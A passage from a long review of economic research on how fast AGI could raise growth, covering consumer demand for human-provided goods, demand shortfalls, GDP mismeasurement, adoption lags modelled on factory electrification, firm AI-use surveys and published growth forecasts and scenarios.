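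AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* proposes using input-output analysis to estimate how fast an automated economy would grow. An input-output table shows how much each industry buys from the others, such as how much electricity steelmakers buy. If machines replace workers in the table, it can help show how fast all the industries could expand together and which would hold the others back. This is better than treating all capital as identical, as most growth models do, though today's tables describe factories designed around human workers.

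China's catch-up growth is still the best evidence of how fast an economy can build. It peaked at about 15 per cent in individual years, and Erdil and Besiroglu note that explosive growth would need only twice that rate, with AI helping to build. That seems possible, but China could buy advanced machinery from richer countries, while a world economy growing at 30 per cent a year would have to make all of its own.

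### Goods that need a person

People pay to watch Magnus Carlsen play chess even though computers play better. Trammell calls such goods "human-intrinsic", because people value them partly for the person who provides them. If customers wanted enough of these goods, people would stay essential however capable machines became.

Trammell starts with the best case for this view. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

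10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods the person consumes and L the quantity of human-provided ones. Machine-made goods can bring up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-provided goods at most 1, so this person hardly cares about the human touch. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before, and its price falls accordingly. If L stays at 1, spending shifts like this:

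| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human-provided goods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

This is the cost disease again, caused by consumers' tastes rather than by limits on what machines can do. It would hold down consumption growth too, because each good's contribution to measured growth is roughly its growth multiplied by its share of spending. When people have 10 machine-made goods each, having 30 per cent more of them adds only about 0.4 per cent to measured consumption.

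Imas has some evidence that the preference is real. In the interview with Patel, he described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more for a one-off print by a human artist than for one by an AI. When he told them there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell sharply, but the price of the AI print did not change. He thinks buyers wanted a connection with the artist. If so, the premium for human work may be hardest to keep for goods that many people can have.

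Imas expects the preference to affect ordinary jobs as well as performances. A doctor might leave all the paperwork and analysis to machines but still deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient. He says nobody has yet collected good data on how much extra people would pay for this.

Trammell nevertheless expects machine-made goods to take over most spending, partly because people keep inventing new things. Mongolians now buy cars and smartphones, but an economist there in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend nearly everything on singers. In the formula, new inventions raise the 10, so people don't run out of machine-made goods worth buying.

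Another reason is that human-provided goods take up time. Many people would not travel by horse even if it were free, because cars are faster and more comfortable. If machine-made entertainment became good enough, spending an evening at a concert by human musicians would mean giving up something better. The comparison with horses is less convincing here, since people ride horses to get somewhere but often see their friends just to be with them.

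Trammell also cites a 2023 study of the US economy by Joachim Hubmer, which found that richer people spend a larger share of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to produce. But as the country became richer, labour's share of income fell, because people kept finding new uses for capital. In an exchange with Imas, Trammell warned against predicting future spending from what billionaires buy today. What a rich person bought in medieval England would have been a poor guide to what an American with $40,000 buys in 2026.

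These arguments are about how income divides between workers and owners, not how fast output grows. If people spent most of their money on natural beaches or historical artefacts, labour's share would fall, but growth would still be slow because nobody can make more of those things. Labour's share could also fall towards zero while wages rose. The arguments about new inventions and about time are the most relevant to growth, because they are reasons to expect people to keep wanting what machines can make.

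A preference for human-provided goods could also leave room for a long boom. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would insist on a human for 5 to 10 per cent of present tasks, and they set σ between consumer goods at 0.7. Under their earlier formula for partial automation, output would then rise between 2,000 and 20,000 times. If people insisted on a human for a quarter of tasks and σ were one third, output would rise eightfold. That is growth of 30 per cent a year if it takes eight years, and under 11 per cent if it takes twenty. On these figures, tastes would limit the eventual level of output more than the speed of growth.

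### Who would buy the output

Even if people wanted the goods, those without wages might be unable to pay for them. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas illustrates this with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants ten of each a day and no more. When machines take over fishing and harvesting, the workers lose their wages and stop buying. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners buy only 200, so output collapses.

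Imas then works through the argument in a model where firms produce only what people will buy:

output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − share of extra income that people spend)

Suppose workers spend 90 per cent of any extra income and owners spend 20 per cent. If labour receives 60 per cent of all income, people spend an average of 62 per cent of extra income, and baseline spending of 38, which does not depend on income, supports output of 100. If AGI cuts labour's share to 5 per cent, the average falls to 23.5 per cent. Cheaper goods raise baseline spending, but only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output therefore falls to about 52. Keeping it at 100 would require baseline spending of 76.5, about twice the original level.

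In this simple version, the money that owners save is never spent. In practice they could invest it, and building machines and power stations counts towards GDP, as consumption does. Imas calculates that keeping output at 100 would require investment to rise from 15 per cent of output to over 50 per cent. If interest rates could not fall far enough to raise investment that much, output would drop to about 37.

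He considers investment on that scale unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. But AGI might well create such projects, which is why households in Korinek and Suh's model invest 56 per cent of output. The same high saving could therefore cause a slump or a boom, depending on whether more machines would earn a good return.

Patel doubts that investors with AGI would decide not to build more data centres for it. The richest people already invest far more than they consume. Mark Zuckerberg could take much larger dividends from Meta, but would rather have it build data centres. Imas largely agrees. He wrote the essay to find out what a shrinking economy would require, and concluded that the conditions were too extreme. Owners would have to stop wanting anything new and see nothing worth investing in, and governments would have to do nothing while most people lost their incomes.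 He still expects weak demand to push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that investment can't entirely replace consumption. If owners spent all their income on more capital, the economy would produce more than people wanted to consume, profits would collapse, and the economy would fill with unused capital, like China's empty cities. But the essay treats shortfalls in demand as temporary problems that governments and central banks can correct. The lasting limit it identifies is that consumers have only 24 hours in a day, so even the comedian Jay Leno, who owns more cars than most people could afford, can't drive them all at once.

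An economy might also save too little. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save out of their wages and those savings pay for the next generation's machines. Software that lasts longer reduces the demand for programmers, so wages fall, saving falls and the stock of machines shrinks. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 per cent, then falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting level. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments and pension funds would have plenty of time to respond.

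Investors might also hold back because they don't know how far automation will go. Epoch AI added this uncertainty to its growth model, along with weaker incentives for AI research and an assumption that displaced workers never move to other tasks. The simulations still produced explosive growth around full automation. Weak demand therefore seems more likely to delay or interrupt growth than to cap it, provided machines can build machines at a reasonable price.

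### What GDP would miss

Life could also change much faster than GDP. Statisticians weight each good by its share of spending, so a good that becomes almost free soon stops affecting the total. Imas gives the example of artificial light, whose real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s. People now use far more light, but they spend so little on it that another large improvement would barely change GDP.

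GDP also leaves out most of the value of what people get for free. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised US growth by 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5 per cent. Other studies find a few tenths of a point. These corrections for websites and social media are small, but free medical advice and private tuition for everyone could be worth much more.

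Statistical agencies can also take years to include new goods. Even then, GDP counts what people pay for a new good, not the most they would have paid for it. If a $10 pill replaced a $50,000 operation, patients would be better off, but spending on each patient's treatment would fall by nearly $50,000. Measured output could fall too, unless statisticians treated the pill as a cheaper version of the operation or the surgeons found other work.

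Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such errors would hide explosive growth. They point out that when agencies revise GDP figures using fuller data, they don't consistently revise them upwards. This shows that early estimates are a fair guide to later ones, but both leave out much the same things. Their better argument is that a technology able to replace human workers would have a far larger effect than computers did, and agencies would have every reason to improve their methods.

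GDP can also rise without making anyone better off. Trammell lists goods that people buy to get ahead of one another, such as weapons, marketing and legal services. If both sides in a lawsuit hired ten times as many AI lawyers, the economy would produce more legal work, but the verdict might well be the same.

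## How fast would AGI be put to use?

Even cheap and abundant AGI would add nothing to output until people used it. The adoption lag is the delay between a technology becoming able to do a task and people using it for that task across the economy. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses a piece in which the trading firm Citadel Securities argues that AI could improve itself very quickly without businesses adopting it any faster.

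### From a capability to a changed business

Before a capability affects output, someone has to turn it into a product that works outside the laboratory, which can take a long time. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a blog post about AI and earlier technologies, gives the example of software that Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

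Customers then have to start using the product. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that London Underground still pays its train drivers nearly twice the national median wage, even though technology that could at least partly replace them has existed for decades.

Finally, businesses have to reorganise to get the full benefit. If AI drafts a contract in a minute but three managers still take a week to approve it, the customer gets it only slightly sooner.

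Figures on the spread of AI often measure only whether people have started using it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours involved it. The share who report using it had risen to 62 per cent by May 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. That figure doesn't show how much work they do with it, or whether their employers have changed anything.

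### Forty years of electric factories

The electric motor is the standard example of a long adoption lag. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the motor spread through American factories.

In most factories of the late nineteenth century, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were running. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the work.

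Manufacturers probably began driving machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s, some gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so they could switch off a department that had no work. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but energy was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so total costs fell by less than 1 per cent.

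The big gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. An engineer who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. (These were the early adopters' own estimates, so they may be generous.)

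However, giving each machine its own motor meant buying five to seven times as much motor capacity, and it made sense only if the factory was worth redesigning. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power for factory machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909 and 78 per cent in 1929. David (1990) puts the halfway point of this shift at roughly 1920, nearly forty years after the first use.

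Productivity growth was also slow to arrive. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity (TFP) in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright think the delay was mainly because replacing old factories that still worked wasn't profitable. In the 1920s, with cheaper electricity and good conditions for investment, firms built new factories around electric motors.

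Electricity was only one cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier, which pushed employers to use labour more efficiently. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that earlier studies attribute a quarter to a half of manufacturing's TFP growth in the 1920s to electrification.

Damron also examined individual factories, using reports from 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent. He tracked the same mills over time to avoid crediting electricity with the success of mills that were already better run. He found that mills that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to those that did not.

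Many owners nevertheless waited, and even those who understood the benefits of electricity could have good reasons to. Water-powered mills were slower to switch than steam-powered ones, probably because their owners had already paid for dams and wheels. Corporations switched more readily than partnerships and individual owners, who may have found it harder to raise the money. A nearby hydroelectric plant also made switching more likely, but only within about 30 kilometres, because the grid was still small.

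Even when factories changed quickly, the whole economy changed much less. David and Wright report that TFP rose 76 per cent in manufacturing over the 1920s but only 22 per cent, or about 2 per cent a year, in the private economy as a whole.

### Why productivity may fall first

Reorganising a business costs money before it brings any benefit. Suppose a company with 100 workers makes 100 units a year, then moves 10 of them off production for two years to redesign how it operates. It now makes 90 units a year with the same payroll, so its measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. The redesign is a valuable investment, but official statistics mostly don't count it as output.

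When the redesign is finished, all 100 workers return to production and make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 90 units to 120, although the company is only a fifth more productive than when it started. The statistics first understate the technology's benefit and then overstate it. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because a graph of it dips and then rises.

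American manufacturing followed a similar path during electrification. By Devine's figures, output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then recovered about half of the loss over the next ten years. Many other things changed over those decades, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall came from investment in new ways of working.

The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, because they could mean that AI has little effect or that firms are still preparing for large gains from it. It can also be used to excuse any disappointing figure, so it is convincing only where firms are visibly spending on retraining and redesign. With AGI the dip might be shallower, since a company could hire extra AGI workers to plan the changes while its staff carried on as before.

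### The case for slow adoption

Tyler Cowen is optimistic about what AI will be able to do but expects it to add only about half a percentage point a year to growth. He calls this figure very much a guess in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a talk in which he still predicted a rise in growth from about 2 to 2.5 per cent.

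One of Cowen's reasons is that much of the economy is slow to adopt anything new. Governments run or subsidise many of its least efficient parts, and because of the cost disease these tend to grow as a share of spending. When someone who works in AI doubted that adoption would be so slow, Cowen suggested sitting in on a university faculty senate meeting to see an example of a slow institution.

He also expects human bottlenecks to matter more as AI gets better. If AI found promising drugs ten times as fast, the supply of new medicines would depend on how quickly regulators approved them. Other bottlenecks include energy shortages and employees who hate AI. He adds shortages of data, sluggish institutions and human stupidity in a remark to The Economist, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*.

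People who work with AI could also be weak links. Cowen thinks the worst performer in a team will soon be a human. A more intelligent AI would then add little, because its human colleagues couldn't use the extra intelligence.

Half a percentage point a year is a small effect. After 30 years, an economy growing at 2.5 per cent would be 16 per cent larger than one growing at 2 per cent. Cowen says the world would be very different by then, but most of that difference would have to be in things GDP doesn't measure.

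His argument about teams is also much weaker for AGI than for the AI of 2025, because if machines can do every job in a team, a company can leave people out of the team. AGI weakens his argument about slow institutions less. A university that rejects today's AI might well reject AGI too, as long as governments and students kept funding it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they compare AI to electricity, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They divide the process into inventing methods, building products, early use, and adaptation by whole industries and legal systems, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. In a conversation published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, Narayanan calls adaptation the slowest stage.

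They don't think better AI would remove these limits. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the delay is obviously harmful. Modernising it requires many organisations to change together, and it is hard to see how better AI would get them to agree.

Slow adoption can also slow technical progress, because developers often need to see a product in use before they know what to fix. According to Second Thoughts' summary of the argument, much of what an organisation knows about its own work is not written down, so AI can't learn it from documents.

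They also distinguish between releasing a capability and people using it. ChatGPT had 100 million users within about two months, but many were just curious, and it took roughly another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on a given day. Their use then rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This example also supports the view that AGI would be put to use quickly, since a delay that looked like human habit disappeared once the software made the choice.

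Older technologies spread slowly too. Roots of Progress (2024) recounts that Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and that farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Railways even increased the demand for horses at first, because horses carried goods to and from the stations.

But steam engines were never light enough for most fields, and farmers switched to tractors after the internal combustion engine arrived. So part of the two hundred years was spent waiting for a better machine. An AGI that can do cognitive and physical tasks is by definition already good enough for every job, so its adoption should not involve that wait. History is better evidence of how long it takes to replace old equipment and change institutions.

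A slow start would also be weak evidence of how far the change would eventually go. *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI could differ from past technologies even if its effects arrive gradually. This seems right, because machines that could do every job might spread as slowly as electric motors did and still produce a completely different economy. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to predict that far ahead, and they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

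### Could AGI install itself?

Unlike an electric motor, AGI could redesign the factory around it. It could write the software that connects it to a company's systems, learn the company's procedures, and train and manage other AGIs. The staff would need few new skills, since anyone who has managed people already knows how to give instructions. Second Thoughts suggests that AI might adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas companies had to adapt jobs to earlier technologies.

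AGI could also save a company money before the company reorganises anything. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved very little because energy was a small part of production costs. Labour receives about two thirds of all income, so if machine workers cost half as much as people, replacing everyone would cut costs by about a third, even if offices and factories kept their old layouts. This is probably the strongest reason to expect AGI to spread faster than electricity did.

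If existing companies still hesitated, new ones could overtake them. Second Thoughts mentions startups, lightly regulated countries, and companies willing to ignore rules, as Uber did with taxi laws. A new company would have no old equipment or habits to give up, and it could staff itself with copies of its best workers.

If companies built around AGI started with 1 per cent of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have half the market in under six years. If their share grew by 30 per cent a year, it would take about 15 years.

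Growth as fast as the annual doubling is most plausible for products like software, which new companies can supply without building much. A new steelmaker needs a steelworks, and a new hospital needs buildings, licences and patients who trust it. Some slow organisations also have no competitors. London Underground, for example, won't lose its passengers to a startup, because the startup would have to dig its own tunnels.

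The speed of adoption also depends on which tasks AGI can do. If it can do only cognitive tasks, people would still have to build the new factories. If it can also do physical work, construction would be faster, but it would still require a site and permission to build. AGI would therefore probably shorten product development, installation and training the most, and delays caused by people withholding consent the least.

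### Would a 20-year lag matter?

Cunningham argues that even a very long adoption lag would barely matter. He assumes that potential output, which is what the economy could produce if it used AGI fully, doubles every year. He also assumes that actual output closes about 3.4 per cent of the gap with potential output each year, a rate that would halve the gap in 20 years if potential output stopped growing.

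After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level. Actual output has more than doubled, even though only 3.4 per cent of the gap between the two closes each year, because the gap has grown so large. Soon actual output is also nearly doubling every year.

Cunningham calls 20 years a very conservative reading of research by the economist Diego Comin. In 2010 Comin and Bart Hobijn studied the spread of 15 technologies in 166 countries, and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. The lag includes years when the technology was still poor, and the average includes countries that adopted late, so the figure can't be converted directly into a half-life for the leading economy.

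A country can also adopt a technology early and then use little of it. The Gradient cites Comin and Martí Mestieri's finding that differences in how intensively countries used new technologies explain much of the difference in their twentieth-century incomes.

The bigger problem with the calculation is that the growth implied by a half-life depends on how the gap between actual and potential output is measured. Cunningham assumes that the economy closes 3.4 per cent of the gap in levels, measured in units of output. If potential output is 32 and actual output is 2, the gap is 30, so output rises by about 1, or 50 per cent. But the economy might instead close 3.4 per cent of the gap in logarithms, which measures how many times output would have to double to reach its potential. Going from 2 to 32 takes four doublings, and 3.4 per cent of that is about 0.14 of a doubling, which raises output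 by only 10 per cent.

The table compares the two rules for different growth rates of potential output. The middle row uses the earlier example in which 100 million AGIs double every year alongside 170 million human workers while capital stays fixed. The figures exclude growth that would have happened without AGI.

| Potential output | Potential after 5 years | Output after 5 years, gap in levels | Output after 5 years, gap in logarithms |
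|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 32 times | 2.9 times | 1.4 times |
| Follows the earlier workforce example | 5.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.16 times |
| Grows by 10% a year | 1.6 times | 1.06 times | 1.05 times |

With Cunningham's yearly doubling, output grows by 55 per cent in the fifth year if the gap is measured in levels, but by about 12 per cent if it is measured in logarithms. In the workforce example, output grows that year by 12 per cent with levels and 6 per cent with logarithms. If potential output grows by 10 per cent a year, actual output grows by less than 2 per cent that year with either measure.

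The levels rule would make sense if each AGI waited separately for someone to give it a job. About 3.4% of the available AGIs would then find work in the first year, whether there were a million or a billion. The logarithmic rule would make sense if an economy could absorb new workers only in proportion to its size, because existing managers, buildings and customers have to accommodate them. The economy might come closer to the levels rule if AGIs could set up companies and hire other AGIs, but the logarithmic rule seems more likely if people had to approve each change. We can't tell from past data which rule would hold, because no earlier technology doubled an economy's potential output every year.

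If potential output kept doubling, a long lag would only postpone fast growth. Growth would reach double digits by the third year under the levels rule and by the fifth under the logarithmic rule. Even under the logarithmic rule, it would pass 30 per cent in year 14. But if potential output grew much more slowly, a 20-year half-life could keep growth in single digits for many years. Cunningham's claim therefore depends mainly on potential output continuing to double, which would require an enormous supply of chips, electricity and equipment.

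### What firms have done with AI so far

The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of firms about their use of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms were using it in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Large firms were more likely to use it, so those 18 per cent employed 32 per cent of workers. Firms expected the share of firms using AI to reach 22 per cent within six months, and it had done so by July 2026.

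If the share of firms using AI kept rising by 4 percentage points every eight months, it would reach half by early 2031. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach half in 2029. Electric motors took about ten years to go from a quarter of factory power to half, so AI seems to be spreading faster. But the comparison makes AI's spread look faster than it is, because a firm counts as a user even if it only uses AI to write advertisements, while the figures for motors measure the share of power they supplied.

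Most firms that use AI do so narrowly. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of them use it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds use it to help people with their tasks, and only 2 per cent report that it has led them to reduce employment. Few of these firms seem to have reorganised around AI.

Adoption is higher in some industries. In the same survey, 50 to 60 per cent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI. Bonney and colleagues found that firms that use AI more broadly tend to perform better. AI may improve performance once it spreads through a company, or successful companies may be able to do more with it.

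AI's effect on productivity may have begun to show in national statistics. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* at first found that the gains in studies of individual tasks were not yet visible in aggregate data. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, Imas wrote that he believed signs of AI's contribution were appearing, though he did not consider the question settled.

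The most detailed evidence comes from software, where AI is most advanced and few regulations slow it down. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Three generations of tools together had these effects:

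| Measure of activity | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Sets of changes saved ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30 per cent more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links, since people still have to review the code and prepare the releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, so more code is a poor substitute for more reviewing.

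Even the extra releases may not have reached many users. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose to varying degrees, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the marketplaces. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

Developers in the study chose whether to adopt the tools, so even in a careful comparison, the apparent effect of AI could be due to their enthusiasm. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Experiments on individual developers have produced mixed results, and one randomised trial in 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower.

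In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) interpret the same evidence more broadly. They describe a programmer's work as deciding what to build, writing the code, and checking and taking responsibility for it. AI has sped up the writing, which took between 9 and 61 per cent of developers' time in earlier studies. They argue that better AI alone won't automate deciding what to build or taking responsibility, because teams have to weigh what users and managers want, and someone has to be accountable for what goes wrong.

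This argument is largely convincing for today's AI, because developers have good reason to check its code. In one set of recorded coding sessions that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, only 44 per cent of the code AI wrote was kept in the saved versions. But an AGI able to do any task a person can do could also talk to users, decide what to build and test the result. If it did these things as well as people, the main reason to keep a person involved would be that the law or the customer required someone to be accountable. That requirement could last a long time, but people could choose to drop it, and some countries or companies might do so before others.

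If human review is so slow because AI is unreliable, releases should begin to catch up with code as the tools improve. So far they have hardly done so. Each doubling of the amount of code went with about 6 per cent more releases for autocomplete, the earliest of the three generations of tools, and about 7 per cent more for all three together.

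## What growth rates do models and forecasters give?

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Forecasts made around the same time also differ. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists a Goldman Sachs estimate of 1.5 points from March 2023 and an estimate of 2.8 points from three academic economists two months later. Much of the spread comes from a few inputs and from whether forecasters have in mind chatbots or machines that can do most jobs.

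### The same formula, ten times apart

The simplest forecasts multiply four numbers:

TFP gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those where firms adopt it × cost saving × labour's share of income

The reasoning is that if a task makes up 2 per cent of an economy's costs and becomes 10 per cent cheaper, total costs fall by 0.2 per cent. Economists call this Hulten's theorem. Daron Acemoglu used the formula in 2024, and so did Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs:

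| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The gap comes from several inputs combined. Aghion and Bunel's figures in the first three rows are 3, 2.2 and 1.5 times Acemoglu's, which multiply to a factor of about ten.

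Acemoglu thinks most of the tasks AI can affect are low in value or ones it can't yet do reliably. Aghion and Bunel start from estimates of what GPT-4 could do once programmers had built additional software around it. Both papers therefore describe the AI of their time and aren't forecasts for AGI.

The formula wouldn't work for AGI because it relies on Hulten's theorem, which is an approximation for small changes. Even if AI affected every task, every firm adopted it and it cut labour costs by 100 per cent, the formula would give a TFP gain of only 57 per cent with Aghion and Bunel's labour share, or 4.6 per cent a year for ten years. That ceiling is an artefact of applying the approximation to a change as large as free labour in every job.

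### Three scenarios for 2030

The Anthropic Institute's model, by Korinek and colleagues, calculates how the rest of the economy responds to similar inputs set at three different levels. It is a task model like Jones and Tonetti's, with the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) set at 0.5. AI can affect only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62 per cent of US workers. On each task, AI either makes the worker more productive or replaces them.

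| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

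All the figures are for the start of 2030, and growth without AI would be 2 per cent. For comparison, growth was 4.7 per cent in 1999, the fastest year of the dot-com boom. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 per cent is slightly below the substantial scenario.

The scenarios are not predictions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. The scenarios leave out advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. The work comes from part of an AI company, which has an interest in people believing that AI will matter, but 18 outside economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, commented on a draft. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary for the public, reports that some of them thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

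In the extreme scenario, TFP rises by 13 per cent, but GDP rises by 32 per cent. The difference comes mostly from extra capital, since every task AI takes over needs hardware. The capital stock ends up 56 per cent larger than it would have been without AI.

In the model, each dollar of annual output requires about $3.50 of capital, so the economy without AI would have roughly $117 trillion of capital in 2030. The extreme scenario needs another $66 trillion, nearly all of it in the three and a half years after mid-2026. That is about $19 trillion a year on top of ordinary investment, in a country whose annual output is a little over $30 trillion. Some of the money could come from abroad, but it is hard to see how anyone could build so much so quickly.

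Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow faster than historical saving rates would allow. They justify this by pointing out that the extra capital is mostly computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and builders can install in a year or two. The choice matters a lot. By the model's equations, if every displaced worker found a new job at once, extreme AI would raise GDP by about 43 per cent. With capital one third as responsive to its return, the gain would be about 29 per cent, and with unlimited capital at today's return, 58 per cent. (Unemployment brings the 43 down to the published 32.)

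Another assumption probably makes the model's estimated gains too small. It treats each performance of a task as a separate input, so a contract that a lawyer reviews alone is a poor substitute for one that AI reviews. Firms that don't adopt AI then become weak links for everyone else. In practice, a law firm that used AI could often take over the clients of one that didn't.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it, and how much time it will save. With the median answers as inputs, the model gives a result close to the substantial scenario. But people disagreed widely, with about 30 per cent expecting AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it and 49 per cent expecting it to at least halve the time.

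Current statistics can't show which scenario the economy is in. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 per cent of tasks, and that people used it for a tenth of that work, with productivity gains of 35 to 57 per cent. These estimates imply that AI had raised TFP by only 0.25 to 0.4 per cent in total. That is already a third to a half of what Acemoglu expected over ten years, but far too small to stand out in data where TFP normally grows by about 1 per cent a year. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

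### If AI could do all cognitive work

Even the extreme scenario stops short of AGI, since AI does only about half of cognitive work. An AGI limited to cognitive tasks would do all of it. The weak-link formula gave an output gain of 50 per cent if AI became infinitely good at all cognitive work, with σ at 0.5. It assumed that displaced workers did nothing else and that the capital stock stayed the same. Relaxing those two assumptions changes the answer considerably:

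| What adjusts after AI takes over all cognitive work | Output multiplies by |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 |
| Displaced workers move to the remaining human jobs | 2 |
| Workers move, and capital grows until its return is back to normal | 4 |

In the last case capital has to quadruple along with output. If that took 15 years, it would add about 9.7 percentage points to annual growth. If it took 30 years, it would add 4.7 points. So an AGI that did no physical work could bring growth close to double digits for over a decade, but only if workers changed jobs and investors built new equipment quickly. Growth would then fall back, because the gain is a one-time rise in the level of output.

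In GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 growth model, the pace of AI progress depends on investment, whereas Korinek and colleagues choose it for each scenario. People decide how much output to spend on computing power, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. AI can eventually automate all tasks, including physical ones, and growth is explosive around that point.

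Adding obstacles such as cautious investors to the model reduced growth less than Epoch AI had expected. The simulations also suggest that investing much more than $500 billion in AI would be worthwhile, because it would eventually raise consumption so much. Investors should do this if the model is right, but real investors may not believe it. Epoch AI concludes that high confidence in either direction is hard to justify.

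In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, where automation continues as it has in the past, growth is only 2.5 per cent by 2075. The two models' results differ mostly because of how soon machines take over the last tasks. In both models, growth explodes if machines do everything.

### What forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues asked people for their forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 professionals from AI companies and policy organisations ("AI experts" in the table below), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

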